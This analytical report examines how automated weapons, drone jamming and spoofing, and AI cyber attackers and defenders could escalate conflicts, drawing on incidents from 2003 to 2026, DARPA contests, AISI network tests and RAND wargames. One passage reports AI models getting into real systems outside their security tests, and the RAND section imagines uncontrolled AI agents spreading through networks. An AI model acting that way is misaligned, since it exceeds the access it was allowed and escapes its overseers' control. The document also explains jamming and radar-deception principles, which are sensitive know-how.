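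There would be little time for an inquiry. A government that has just lost an aircraft to a rival may feel it has only hours or days to respond. In August 1940, Britain took a single night to answer the mistaken bombing of London, though it was already at war with Germany. Inquiries can take much longer. Britain published its summary of the Tornado case 14 months after the shootdown. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the public still lacked a full explanation almost seven months after the Kuwait shootdown. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause.

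The danger would depend heavily on what the weapon hit. If a laser shot down a rival's small surveillance drone, the rival would probably respond with a protest, judging by how governments have reacted to losing much more expensive drones. Shooting down a crewed jet would be far more serious. An air-defense battery might not tell the two apart, since Patriot software classified one crewed jet as an anti-radiation missile and people at several posts reportedly mistook another for a ballistic missile.

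A second mistake would be even harder to explain away. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, American commanders knew what had gone wrong and changed their procedures, but a Patriot still destroyed the F/A-18 within weeks. An ally could accept the second loss as a failure of the new procedures, but a rival that had just been assured the first shot was an accident would have good reason to doubt that assurance.

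## How do jamming and deception change machine behaviour and the risk of escalation?

Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003 even though nobody was trying to deceive them, but opponents usually do try to deceive each other's systems. Electronic warfare is the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an opponent's systems. It can keep a clash small, because a defender can stop a drone without firing. It can also make a government suspect that an attack is coming, or send an armed drone into a country that has no part in the war. The evidence on these effects comes mostly from remotely piloted drones and from attack drones that fly to coordinates set before launch.

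### Noise, false positions and false targets

Jamming drowns out a signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if a pilot is 10 kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. A drone therefore tends to lose its control link near whatever the jammer protects, where the pilot most needs control.

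Satellite navigation is even easier to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. In open air, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres from the receiver arrives thousands of times stronger than the satellite signals.

Spoofing imitates satellite signals, whereas jamming blocks them. A receiver that accepts the false signals calculates a wrong position, and the autopilot corrects an error that does not exist. If the signals place a drone 10 kilometres east of its true position, it turns west to get back on course and ends up 10 kilometres too far west.

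Defenders' sensors can also be deceived. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, so a device that records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy 10 microseconds late creates a false target 1.5 kilometres behind the real one. Cheap decoy drones also create false targets, and Russia has sent them along with its Shaheds since 2024, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

### What a drone does when the link fails

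A drone that loses contact with its operator follows preset instructions to hover, land, fly back to its starting point or carry on. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the AP that a jammed drone would either land or fly back. But Ash Alexander-Cooper, of the counter-drone company Dedrone, said Russia now programs some drones so that their "home" is the target. Jamming one of those drones would send it to its target.

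Flying home also requires the drone to know where it is, so the outcome depends on which signals it has lost.

| What the drone has lost | What it can still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Hover, land, return or follow a stored route | "Home" may be the target |
| Satellite navigation | Follow its pilot's commands or use inertial navigation | It drifts off course |
| Both | Continue on inertial navigation, land or crash | Nobody can correct its course or recall it |
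| Neither, but it accepts false satellite signals | Follow its route, displaced by the false position | It may cross a border while its instruments show it on course |

Inertial navigation uses gyroscopes and earlier position fixes to estimate a drone's position. Small errors add up. A one-degree heading error puts the drone 14 kilometres off course after 800 kilometres, and a three-degree error puts it 42 kilometres off.

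Jamming pushes both sides to move decisions on board, because a drone that can operate without a signal has an advantage. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025 with drones launched from trucks, its security service said that artificial intelligence partly piloted them along a planned route if they lost their signal. The Russian V2U reportedly also chooses its own targets. As an alternative to autonomy, both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot disrupt. The cable keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range.

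For escalation, the drawback of a drone that needs no signal is that its owner may have no way to call it back.

### RAND's robot tanks

A RAND wargame, separate from the one on deterrence, examined the same weakness on land. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles. An American company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers, fought a Russian force with conventional armoured vehicles. The game had two scenarios, which Keller (2021) describes in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...*. In one, people steered the American robots remotely, and in the other, set in the 2030s, the robots were fully autonomous.

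Compared with the autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that the opponent could easily exploit. The rules let players jam the robots, and Keller adds that an opponent could also disable them by destroying the crewed vehicles that controlled them. Those crewed vehicles have to stay close to the robots. In a US Army demonstration at Fort Irwin, California, five soldiers rode in a single vehicle behind two robots to stay within radio range, the trade publication Breaking Defense reported.

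Players used the robots as armed scouts and often as bait. This fits the moral hazard that drones create in a crisis.

The researchers ran each scenario only once. They had written the vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so the result partly follows from their assumptions. They also had to estimate how well the autonomous vehicles would perform. According to the 2025 journal version by Tarraf and colleagues, the army had no plans for vehicles that detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention. The game is reasonable evidence that jamming gives armies a motive to automate, but it provides little evidence about escalation because the two sides were already at war at the start.

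### Jammers that learn

An ordinary jammer carries a library of known signals, with a stored response to each. When it meets a new signal, specialists have to record it, work out a response and update the library, which can take weeks or longer. An adaptive jammer tries to do this during the mission. It measures the new signal's frequency, bandwidth and timing, and compares them with the kinds of signal it was trained on. Then it tries a countermeasure and monitors how the opposing radio responds. If the radio goes quiet or jumps to another frequency, the countermeasure probably had some effect. The jammer then uses a learned policy to choose its next countermeasure based on that response.

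The radio can adapt as well. Suppose it has 50 channels and the jammer can block five at a time. If the radio hops between channels at random, 90% of its messages get through however well the jammer adapts, because there is no pattern to learn. A radio that mostly uses the channels that worked recently does better against a jammer that keeps blocking the same ones, but an adaptive jammer can learn which channels the radio prefers and block those. The radio then switches channels, the jammer follows, and this may repeat without either gaining a lasting advantage.

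Jamming and frequency changes can be automatic reactions on both sides, as in a flash war, but they need not escalate. A jammer's power is limited, and changing frequency harms nobody. The risk is greater when a response can go beyond radio signals, for example if software responds to jamming by launching a missile that homes in on the jammer. A jammer that covers more and more frequencies to block a radio that keeps changing frequency may also disrupt phones or airliners' navigation in a neighbouring country.

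Frequency hopping is decades old. Researchers have studied learning jammers since at least the early 2010s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded one programme against radio links (BLADE) and another against radars (ARC). Armed forces keep their jammers' abilities secret, so it is hard to tell how much of this research has reached the field. The adaptations the AP described in 2025 were simpler, such as fibre-optic cables, false "home" points and chains of Russian drones that relay a signal farther. Engineers and operators devised these, much as people designed the countermoves between Russia's jets and Ukraine's interceptors.

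### A shot that nobody has to fire

On 18 July 2019, the American amphibious ship USS Boxer was entering the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian drone approached. President Trump said that it came within 1,000 yards and ignored commands to stay away. The Pentagon (2019) said only that the ship had taken "defensive action". US Central Command later said there had been two drones. The crew saw one crash into the sea but did not see what happened to the other, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines may have bagged a second Iranian drone*.

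The War Zone's *Marine Anti-Drone Buggies On USS Boxer Knocked Down “Threatening” Iranian Drone* (2019) cites reports that a Marine Corps all-terrain vehicle parked on the flight deck had jammed the drone, so no missile seems to have been involved. AP's *Iran denies Trump's claim that the U.S. destroyed its drone* (2019) notes that officials did not publicly explain the method.

Trump called Iran's action "provocative and hostile" and said that the United States had acted in self-defence. Iran said that the drone had been on routine surveillance and that all its drones had returned safely. As proof, the Revolutionary Guard released video that it said the drone had filmed over three hours. An American official replied that the evidence was "very clear" (Hafezi and Holland, 2019, *Iran Denies Losing Drone in Strait of Hormuz*). Because Iran had denied the loss, it had no public reason to retaliate.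 Its foreign minister was in New York at the time, where he suggested that Iran could accept wider nuclear inspections in return for an end to sanctions.

Jamming probably made it easier for Iran to deny losing the drone. It leaves no missile trail, and a drone that falls into the sea after losing its signal could have failed by itself. But Russia also denied losing a drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015, so the absence of a crew may explain Iran's denial just as well as the use of jamming does. The timing also matters, because Trump had called off his airstrike on Iran less than a month earlier and both governments had recently seen how close they were to a fight.

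Jamming can also make an aircraft crash, as happened to the drone the Boxer jammed. This can happen even though jamming destroys nothing directly and a crew can switch it off at once. An armed drone that crashes in a town because of jamming can kill people there.

### Blinding the other side

Attackers try to blind radars and cut communications before they strike. A defender whose screens fill with noise therefore has reason to fear an attack, and has lost the sensors that could show whether one is coming.

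Jamming is less alarming when it is common. Suppose a rival jams on 90% of the days when it attacks and on 5% of other days. Jamming then multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If attacks come on one day in 1,000, the chance rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%, which may justify an alert but not a pre-emptive strike. If the rival also jams on 90% of other days, jamming does not change the odds. Constant jamming is in that sense less provocative, but it can also hide a real attack. In early 1942, Germany gradually increased its jamming of British coastal radars over several weeks so that operators got used to it, then sent three large warships through the English Channel in February.

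Jamming is harder to handle when a defence is automatic. If its designers treat the loss of a sensor as a hostile act, a burst of interference could set it off. If they make it hold fire whenever it loses a sensor, an opponent can stop it from firing by jamming it. Handing control to a person is the obvious compromise, but that person would also lack the sensor's data. For this reason, some proposed rules between rivals would put warning sensors off limits.

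### Nineteen violations over Poland

Jamming also sends machines off course, and governments then have to decide whether the change of course was deliberate. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Poland recorded 19 violations of its airspace during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down three or four drones. Nobody died, but debris that probably came from a NATO missile damaged a house near Lublin, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

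Governments explained the incursion in incompatible ways:

- Poland called it deliberate. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said that one or two drones might have malfunctioned but that 19 could not have crossed by accident.
- Russia denied that it had targeted Poland, without denying that its drones had been there, as the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?* pointed out.
- Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming by Russia and Ukraine had sent some of the drones off course.
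- Trump said it "may have been a mistake", which Polish leaders rejected, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a possible accident* (2025).
- NATO's commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, said that the alliance did not yet know.

Sikorski's argument from numbers holds if the drones strayed independently. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones in a night and each has an independent one in 100 chance of straying. Four would stray on average, and the chance of 19 or more would be below one in ten million. But faults caused by jamming are linked, because a single spoofer could mislead every drone that passed through its area. In that case, 19 strays are not much harder to explain than one.

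The distance the drones flew into Poland is better evidence of intent. Withington argued that jammed drones would have landed or turned back, and that drones on inertial navigation could have flown that far only if Russia had given them a mission in Poland. His argument doesn't rule out spoofing, which can send a drone far off course. In Polskie Radio's *Experts debunk false claims about drones over Poland* (2025), Mariusz Cielma, editor of a Polish military technology magazine, rejected the claim that Ukrainian jamming of satellite navigation was to blame. Deliberate action seems more likely, but nobody has published proof, such as the routes stored in the drones.

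The type of drone did not settle the question either. Most were thought to be Gerberas, which can serve as decoys or carry explosives. Two months later, a Polish general said an investigation had found explosive charges in several of the drones, including supposed decoys, as UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely real threat* (2025) reports.

Poland described the incursion as an attack but handled it as an air-defence problem. Its prime minister said the country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War. The government held an emergency meeting and took its case to the UN Security Council, where a deputy foreign minister cited 19 violations over seven hours, according to Sydorenko (2025), writing for the Warsaw Institute. It did not strike back at Russia. Doubt about intent made restraint easier, since a government that cannot prove an incursion was deliberate has a reason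 to wait. The same doubt lets a rival test defences with less risk of retaliation.

### Strays in 2026

In 2026 the drones that strayed into NATO countries were mostly Ukrainian. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and on 25 March one of its drones hit the chimney of an Estonian power station and another crashed in Latvia. Both may have been on their way to the port of Ust-Luga, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Ust-Luga is only a few dozen kilometres from Estonia, so a heading error of about three degrees on a long flight without satellite navigation could carry a drone across the border.

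On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones damaged empty oil tanks at Rēzekne in Latvia. Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian electronic warfare, and Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that Russia was diverting the drones deliberately. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. But Sybiha had an incentive to blame Russia, because the drones were Ukraine's. Later that month, a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation into how Russia was diverting the drones was still going on.

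A senior Swedish military source gave a different explanation in Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The source said Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a route along the border leaves less room for error when jamming starts.

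The Baltic governments mostly held Russia responsible. The Rēzekne drones were Ukrainian, but Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires because they had come from Russian territory. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace after being diverted* (2026) lists this and other official reactions. Estonian officials told Ukraine to control its drones better. These states support Ukraine, so their patience with its drones doesn't show how they would treat an armed drone that Russia admitted launching.

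The drones still did political damage. Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned within a week of the Rēzekne strike. On 15 May, Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people in and around Helsinki to stay indoors, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). The armed forces later said no drone had entered Finnish airspace that day.

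Repeated incursions also made NATO quicker to fire. Latvian officials first said they had not shot down the Rēzekne drones because they could not guarantee the safety of people below. The defence minister then declared that drones "must be shot down". On 19 May, a Romanian jet destroyed a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. NATO told Reuters it was the first time its Baltic air mission had fired a missile in the alliance's defence. NATO jets first shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, according to Zavadska's *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert* (2026). They shot down another on 14 August, and the alliance opened an investigation, according to *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace* (2026) by the Singaporean news channel CNA.

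Jets did not fire on every drone. On 1 September, one drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva and turned back before the border. Another crossed into Estonia half an hour later, and Turkish jets held their fire, as Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*.

Russia took the same flights as evidence of collusion and accused the Baltic states of opening their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. The Baltic states called the accusation "completely baseless" in a joint statement quoted in European Pravda's *Baltic states reject Russia's accusations of allowing Ukraine to use their airspace* (2026). In May, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and that Russia would fire back. Latvia's envoy called this "pure fiction". A Baltic security official thought the threats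 were mainly for Russian audiences, but Linas Kojala, who heads a research centre in Vilnius, saw a real risk of unintended escalation. If Russia struck Latvia because it sincerely believed Latvia was helping Ukraine, a navigation error would have widened the war.

Belarus and Lithuania remained in some contact. At 22:47 on 10 November, Belarus told Lithuania that unidentified objects were heading its way, and a drone crossed the border about 13 minutes later. Fighter jets failed to shoot it down, and the prime minister said fragments of one of their missiles had landed near the town of Biržai, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). Belarus did not say in its warning who had launched the drone, but the warning made a surprise attack less likely.

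On 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone at an intruder that had briefly crossed its eastern border. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not say whose drone it had chased or whether it had destroyed it (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Even wreckage might not have shown who sent the drone. Lithuania had warned in August that Russia might attack Baltic infrastructure with fake Ukrainian drones (Euronews, 2026, *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns*).

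## Do automated attack and defence in cyberspace escalate?

The wreckage of a stray drone proves that something crossed the border, even if it doesn't show who sent it. An attack on a computer network may leave only records, some of which the attacker can falsify. Automatic reactions are also easier to build in a network, because they don't require moving any hardware. Yet governments have seldom answered a cyberattack with military force. But that record comes mostly from operations that people planned and ran, and the newest tests of autonomous AI attackers took place in a network that nobody was actively defending.

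### Repairing one's own network or entering someone else's

Automated defence inside a network detects unusual activity, isolates the affected computers so that an intruder can't get any further, and patches the software flaw that let the intruder in. It does all this on machines the defender controls. The attacker loses access but suffers no damage, so an automated system on the other side has no attack to respond to. In the feedback model, such a defence has a = 0, like a warship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

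Striking back means entering or disabling someone else's computer, perhaps to stop an attack at its source. The owner will see this as an attack. If the owner's system also strikes back automatically, the two sides are attacking each other, and the clash can grow.

Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the magazine Wired in 2014 about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. By his account, it would detect and block foreign cyberattacks and could strike back with no person involved. The agency did not confirm this. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 would have let companies enter an attacker's computers under certain conditions, but it left the decision to people and never became law.

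Snowden objected to automatic counterstrikes because the visible source of an attack is often not the attacker. Hackers commonly work through computers they have taken over. If the last machine in the chain belongs to a hospital in a third country, the counterstrike would hit the hospital.

A third country could start a fight between two others. Suppose country C attacks country A through computers in country B. A's system strikes the computers in B. As far as B can tell, A fired first, so B's system strikes A. Both systems have followed their rules, and neither government has decided to attack. This would be accidental escalation, because it began when A's system misidentified the attacker.

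AI agents have already entered the wrong networks without anyone trying to frame a rival. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while undergoing security tests, AI models built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) got into real systems outside the tests. If one of those systems had belonged to a rival's armed forces, they would have had little way to tell a stray test from a deliberate intrusion.

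### Seven machines in Las Vegas

The clearest example of programs attacking and defending against each other without human help is still the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven teams competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each team had built one system and could not help it during the final.

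The organisers gave every system the same flawed programs to run as services on its own server. Each system had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. A referee checked the results.

The systems earned three kinds of score, which *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) summarises. Security rewarded a system for keeping rivals out, and evaluation rewarded it for demonstrating weaknesses in their software. Availability measured whether its own services still worked properly and at normal speed. The formula was hard to find even for people who followed the contest closely. The blog post *the only winning move* complains that DARPA's broadcast showed two contradictory versions, and eventually takes this one from a brochure:

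score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

The organisers calculated this score for each service in each round and added up the results. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, a service with no availability scored zero however secure it was; otherwise, the safest strategy would have been to switch every service off.

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that a service also counted as unavailable while its system was patching it. A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a service earns 200 points in a round without a break-in, 100 in a round with one, and none in the one round it takes to patch. N rounds remain, each with probability p of a break-in.

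- Leaving the flaw alone earns N × (200 − 100p) points on average.
- Patching at once earns 200 × (N − 1), if the patch then keeps everybody out.

A system should patch only if p × N, the number of break-ins it expects in the remaining rounds, is above 2. With 50 rounds left, a 10% chance of a break-in per round justifies a patch (five expected break-ins), but a 1% chance does not (0.5 expected break-ins).

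*Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the systems exploited only 20 of the 87 flawed programs. For the other 67, the time lost to patching may have had no benefit, although some of the patches may have prevented break-ins. One competitor later simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that such an entry would have finished third.

Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Computerworld reported that it won even though it was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds, which fits the simulation. DARPA (2016) then announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference, where it finished last against human teams.

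The contest provides less evidence about escalation than its format suggests. The rules gave every system a reason to attack every rival from the start, and no system gained more by retaliating harder against its attacker. No system could attack anything outside the game. According to Computerworld, the programs applied preset policies, so they had not learned how to fight from experience. The contest does show that a defence can harm the defender, which gives an automated defender a reason to hold back but does not restrain an automated attacker.

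### A contest without opponents

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran for two years and ended in August 2025. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, explains that each system worked separately on software from the organisers. Unlike in the previous contest, teams did not attack each other. The software was open source, freely available code of the kind much of the internet depends on.

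The systems again had to work alone. Teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, so a single fault could stop a whole entry, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Teams also had limited budgets for computing and for the language models that most of the 2025 systems relied on.

In the final, each task began with an ordinary software development event, such as a code change. A system could then submit a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, or an assessment of a flaw reported by another tool. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, says points reflected how much work a submission would save a developer. Patches earned the most, between three and six points each. Wrong patches brought penalties, and an accuracy multiplier lowered the score of a system that guessed too often. DARPA announced that the finalists had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

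This kind of automated defence cannot start a conflict, because the systems never touched anyone else's computers. But repairing code in a contest is easier than repairing a network in use. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Attackers can see whether an attack has worked and lose little if it fails, whereas defenders often can't tell whether a measure has helped, and a bad patch can shut down the service it was meant to protect.

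Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He suggests judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is meanwhile building Cyber Shield, a set of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, although Chismon, its own official, thinks nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

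If Chismon is right, attack will become automated sooner than defence. Fighting between autonomous systems would then be less likely in the near term, but people would have to deal with a growing number of automated attacks.

### What AI attackers can do

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate way in.

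Two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

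The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress has been quick, as no model had completed the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public versions should be less dangerous. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A more important limitation for studying escalation is that no active defenders tried to find or remove the models, so the test shows how well a machine attacks but not how two machines react to each other.

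The times in the table also suggest that some cyberattacks are slow enough for people to counter. The damage at the end of an attack may take seconds, but the models usually needed most of a day or longer to reach that stage, so a defender who notices the intrusion may have hours to respond.

Real attackers have begun to use AI agents too. The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Earlier that month, its annual report had described a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agents were fast, cheap and exhaustive, but they were also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

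One of the software packages behind these attacks was reportedly involved in a breach of the European Commission in October. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. A defender who recognises the software therefore learns little about who is attacking, and an automatic counterstrike would be based on no better information.

### Why cyberattacks seldom lead to military strikes

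Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber operations between rival states since 2000 for their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). The operations rarely forced concessions or led to serious escalation. When victims responded, they tended to do so mildly and often by similar means.

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used survey experiments to show that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. The means of attack therefore seems to form a threshold for retaliation, separate from the amount of damage.

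The historical record shows what governments did, but it omits operations that nobody discovered or disclosed. It also reflects caution by attackers, who probably avoided the targets most likely to provoke a war. The survey compares reactions to identical damage, which is not possible with the historical record, but its respondents were not running a government.

Governments sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid escalation, as the United States did after Iran shot down one of its drones in June 2019. States generally don't answer cyberattacks with military force, although in May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers worked. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire that weekend, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

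All of this evidence predates cheap AI agents, but the pattern may last. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, although it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A government that in 2015 wanted to spy without starting a war probably still does.

Repeated attempts can succeed even against a well-protected target, however. Suppose the target resists 99% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At $168 each, the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's test, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. Many groups that could never have hired a team of skilled hackers for a year could afford that. Real attempts on the same target are not independent. A defence that stops the first may stop the rest, but an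 agent can also learn from its failures.

More attackers would mean more incidents that no government had authorised. Agents may also lack the caution that has limited the harm from past cyberattacks. A human hacker who gets into a power station's controls may realise that going further could kill people. An agent instructed to disrupt as much as possible might carry on. Restraint after a cyberattack therefore seems likely to last where governments keep choosing their targets with care. It is much less certain after an attack that kills people by mistake, because few cyberattacks have killed anyone and there is little evidence of how a government would react.

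### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise began with such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise in 2025, each with different players. It reports that 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers.

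In the scenario, a cyberattack has struck drones, robots, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response even though American intelligence agencies didn't know who was responsible.

Their preferred responses depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response | China's role |
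|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. In the Polish case, by contrast, doubt about whether the drones had been sent on purpose made restraint easier. The deaths in Los Angeles and the fear of a second attack may explain the difference.

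The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, most of them defensive steps at home. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide. Mobilising against China in the first week would have antagonised the country whose help they now needed most. All four groups wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency, set up in advance.

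Like the earlier RAND wargame on deterrence, this exercise shows what people might do, but not how likely they are to do it. Nobody played China, so the players never faced a Chinese response. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs. The players discussed an attack by machines but had no automated weapons of their own to manage, so the exercise tests human judgement under uncertainty.

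### Outages that look like attacks

A failure that nobody caused on purpose can raise the same question of who is responsible. In November 2026, several large American organisations had serious computer problems within six days. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the causes they gave:

- On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights in the country for more than four hours. Work to replace old copper wiring at a site in Arkansas had overwhelmed an ageing system with data.
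- On 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several major banks.
- On 17 November, an internal update at Apple disrupted Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud for some users.
- On the same day, a classified network at the NSA slowed down during scheduled maintenance.

Microsoft's email service also failed for most of a day. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) reports that the White House saw no evidence of a cyberattack, while members of Congress from both parties asked for a fuller explanation.

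So many failures in one week look suspicious only if they are independent, as with the 19 drones over Poland. A shared cause, such as a rush of software updates, could produce a cluster without any attacker. AI now finds flaws so quickly that companies are issuing fixes at an extraordinary rate. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs on much of the world's computing equipment, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. That leaves less time to test each fix.

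There is some evidence that this rush contributed to the November failures. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. But officials have not linked the outages to each other, and the flight grounding had a different cause. People seem to have made the changes, so none of these cases is known to be a failure of autonomous defence.

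But an autonomous defence could cause the same confusion faster. If it wrongly isolated a military network during a crisis, commanders would lose their communications just when they most feared an attack. The defence might even have recorded an intrusion as its reason for acting. Someone would have to establish whether there had been an intruder before anyone could safely respond.

That kind of inquiry takes time and qualified people. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious incidents, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and has not replaced them (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Most of the organisations affected in November have therefore had to investigate themselves. Their explanations may all be correct, but a rival accused of causing such an outage would have no independent finding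 to cite in its defence.

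## Do learned policies and language models escalate more than people?

An autonomous system's behavior in a conflict comes from rules its designers wrote or from training. Claims that training makes software more likely than people to escalate are based on two very different kinds of system. Learned policies fly aircraft or play combat games, issuing commands many times a second. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text, and researchers have asked them to play the roles of presidents and generals.

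The evidence doesn't show that learned policies or language models consistently escalate more than people. How aggressive a learned policy is depends mainly on the reward it was trained with. Language models have used nuclear weapons freely in some games and avoided them in others, and when researchers gave experts and models the same crisis, the results were mixed. All of this evidence comes from simulations, apart from a few test flights.

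### How reward produces aggression

Engineers usually train such policies through reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward, and the training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. If attacking raises its total reward, the software learns to attack without anyone telling it to.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained two agents to collect apples on a small grid. Each apple earned one point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no points. When apples grew back quickly, the agents learned to gather side by side. They learned to shoot more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer.

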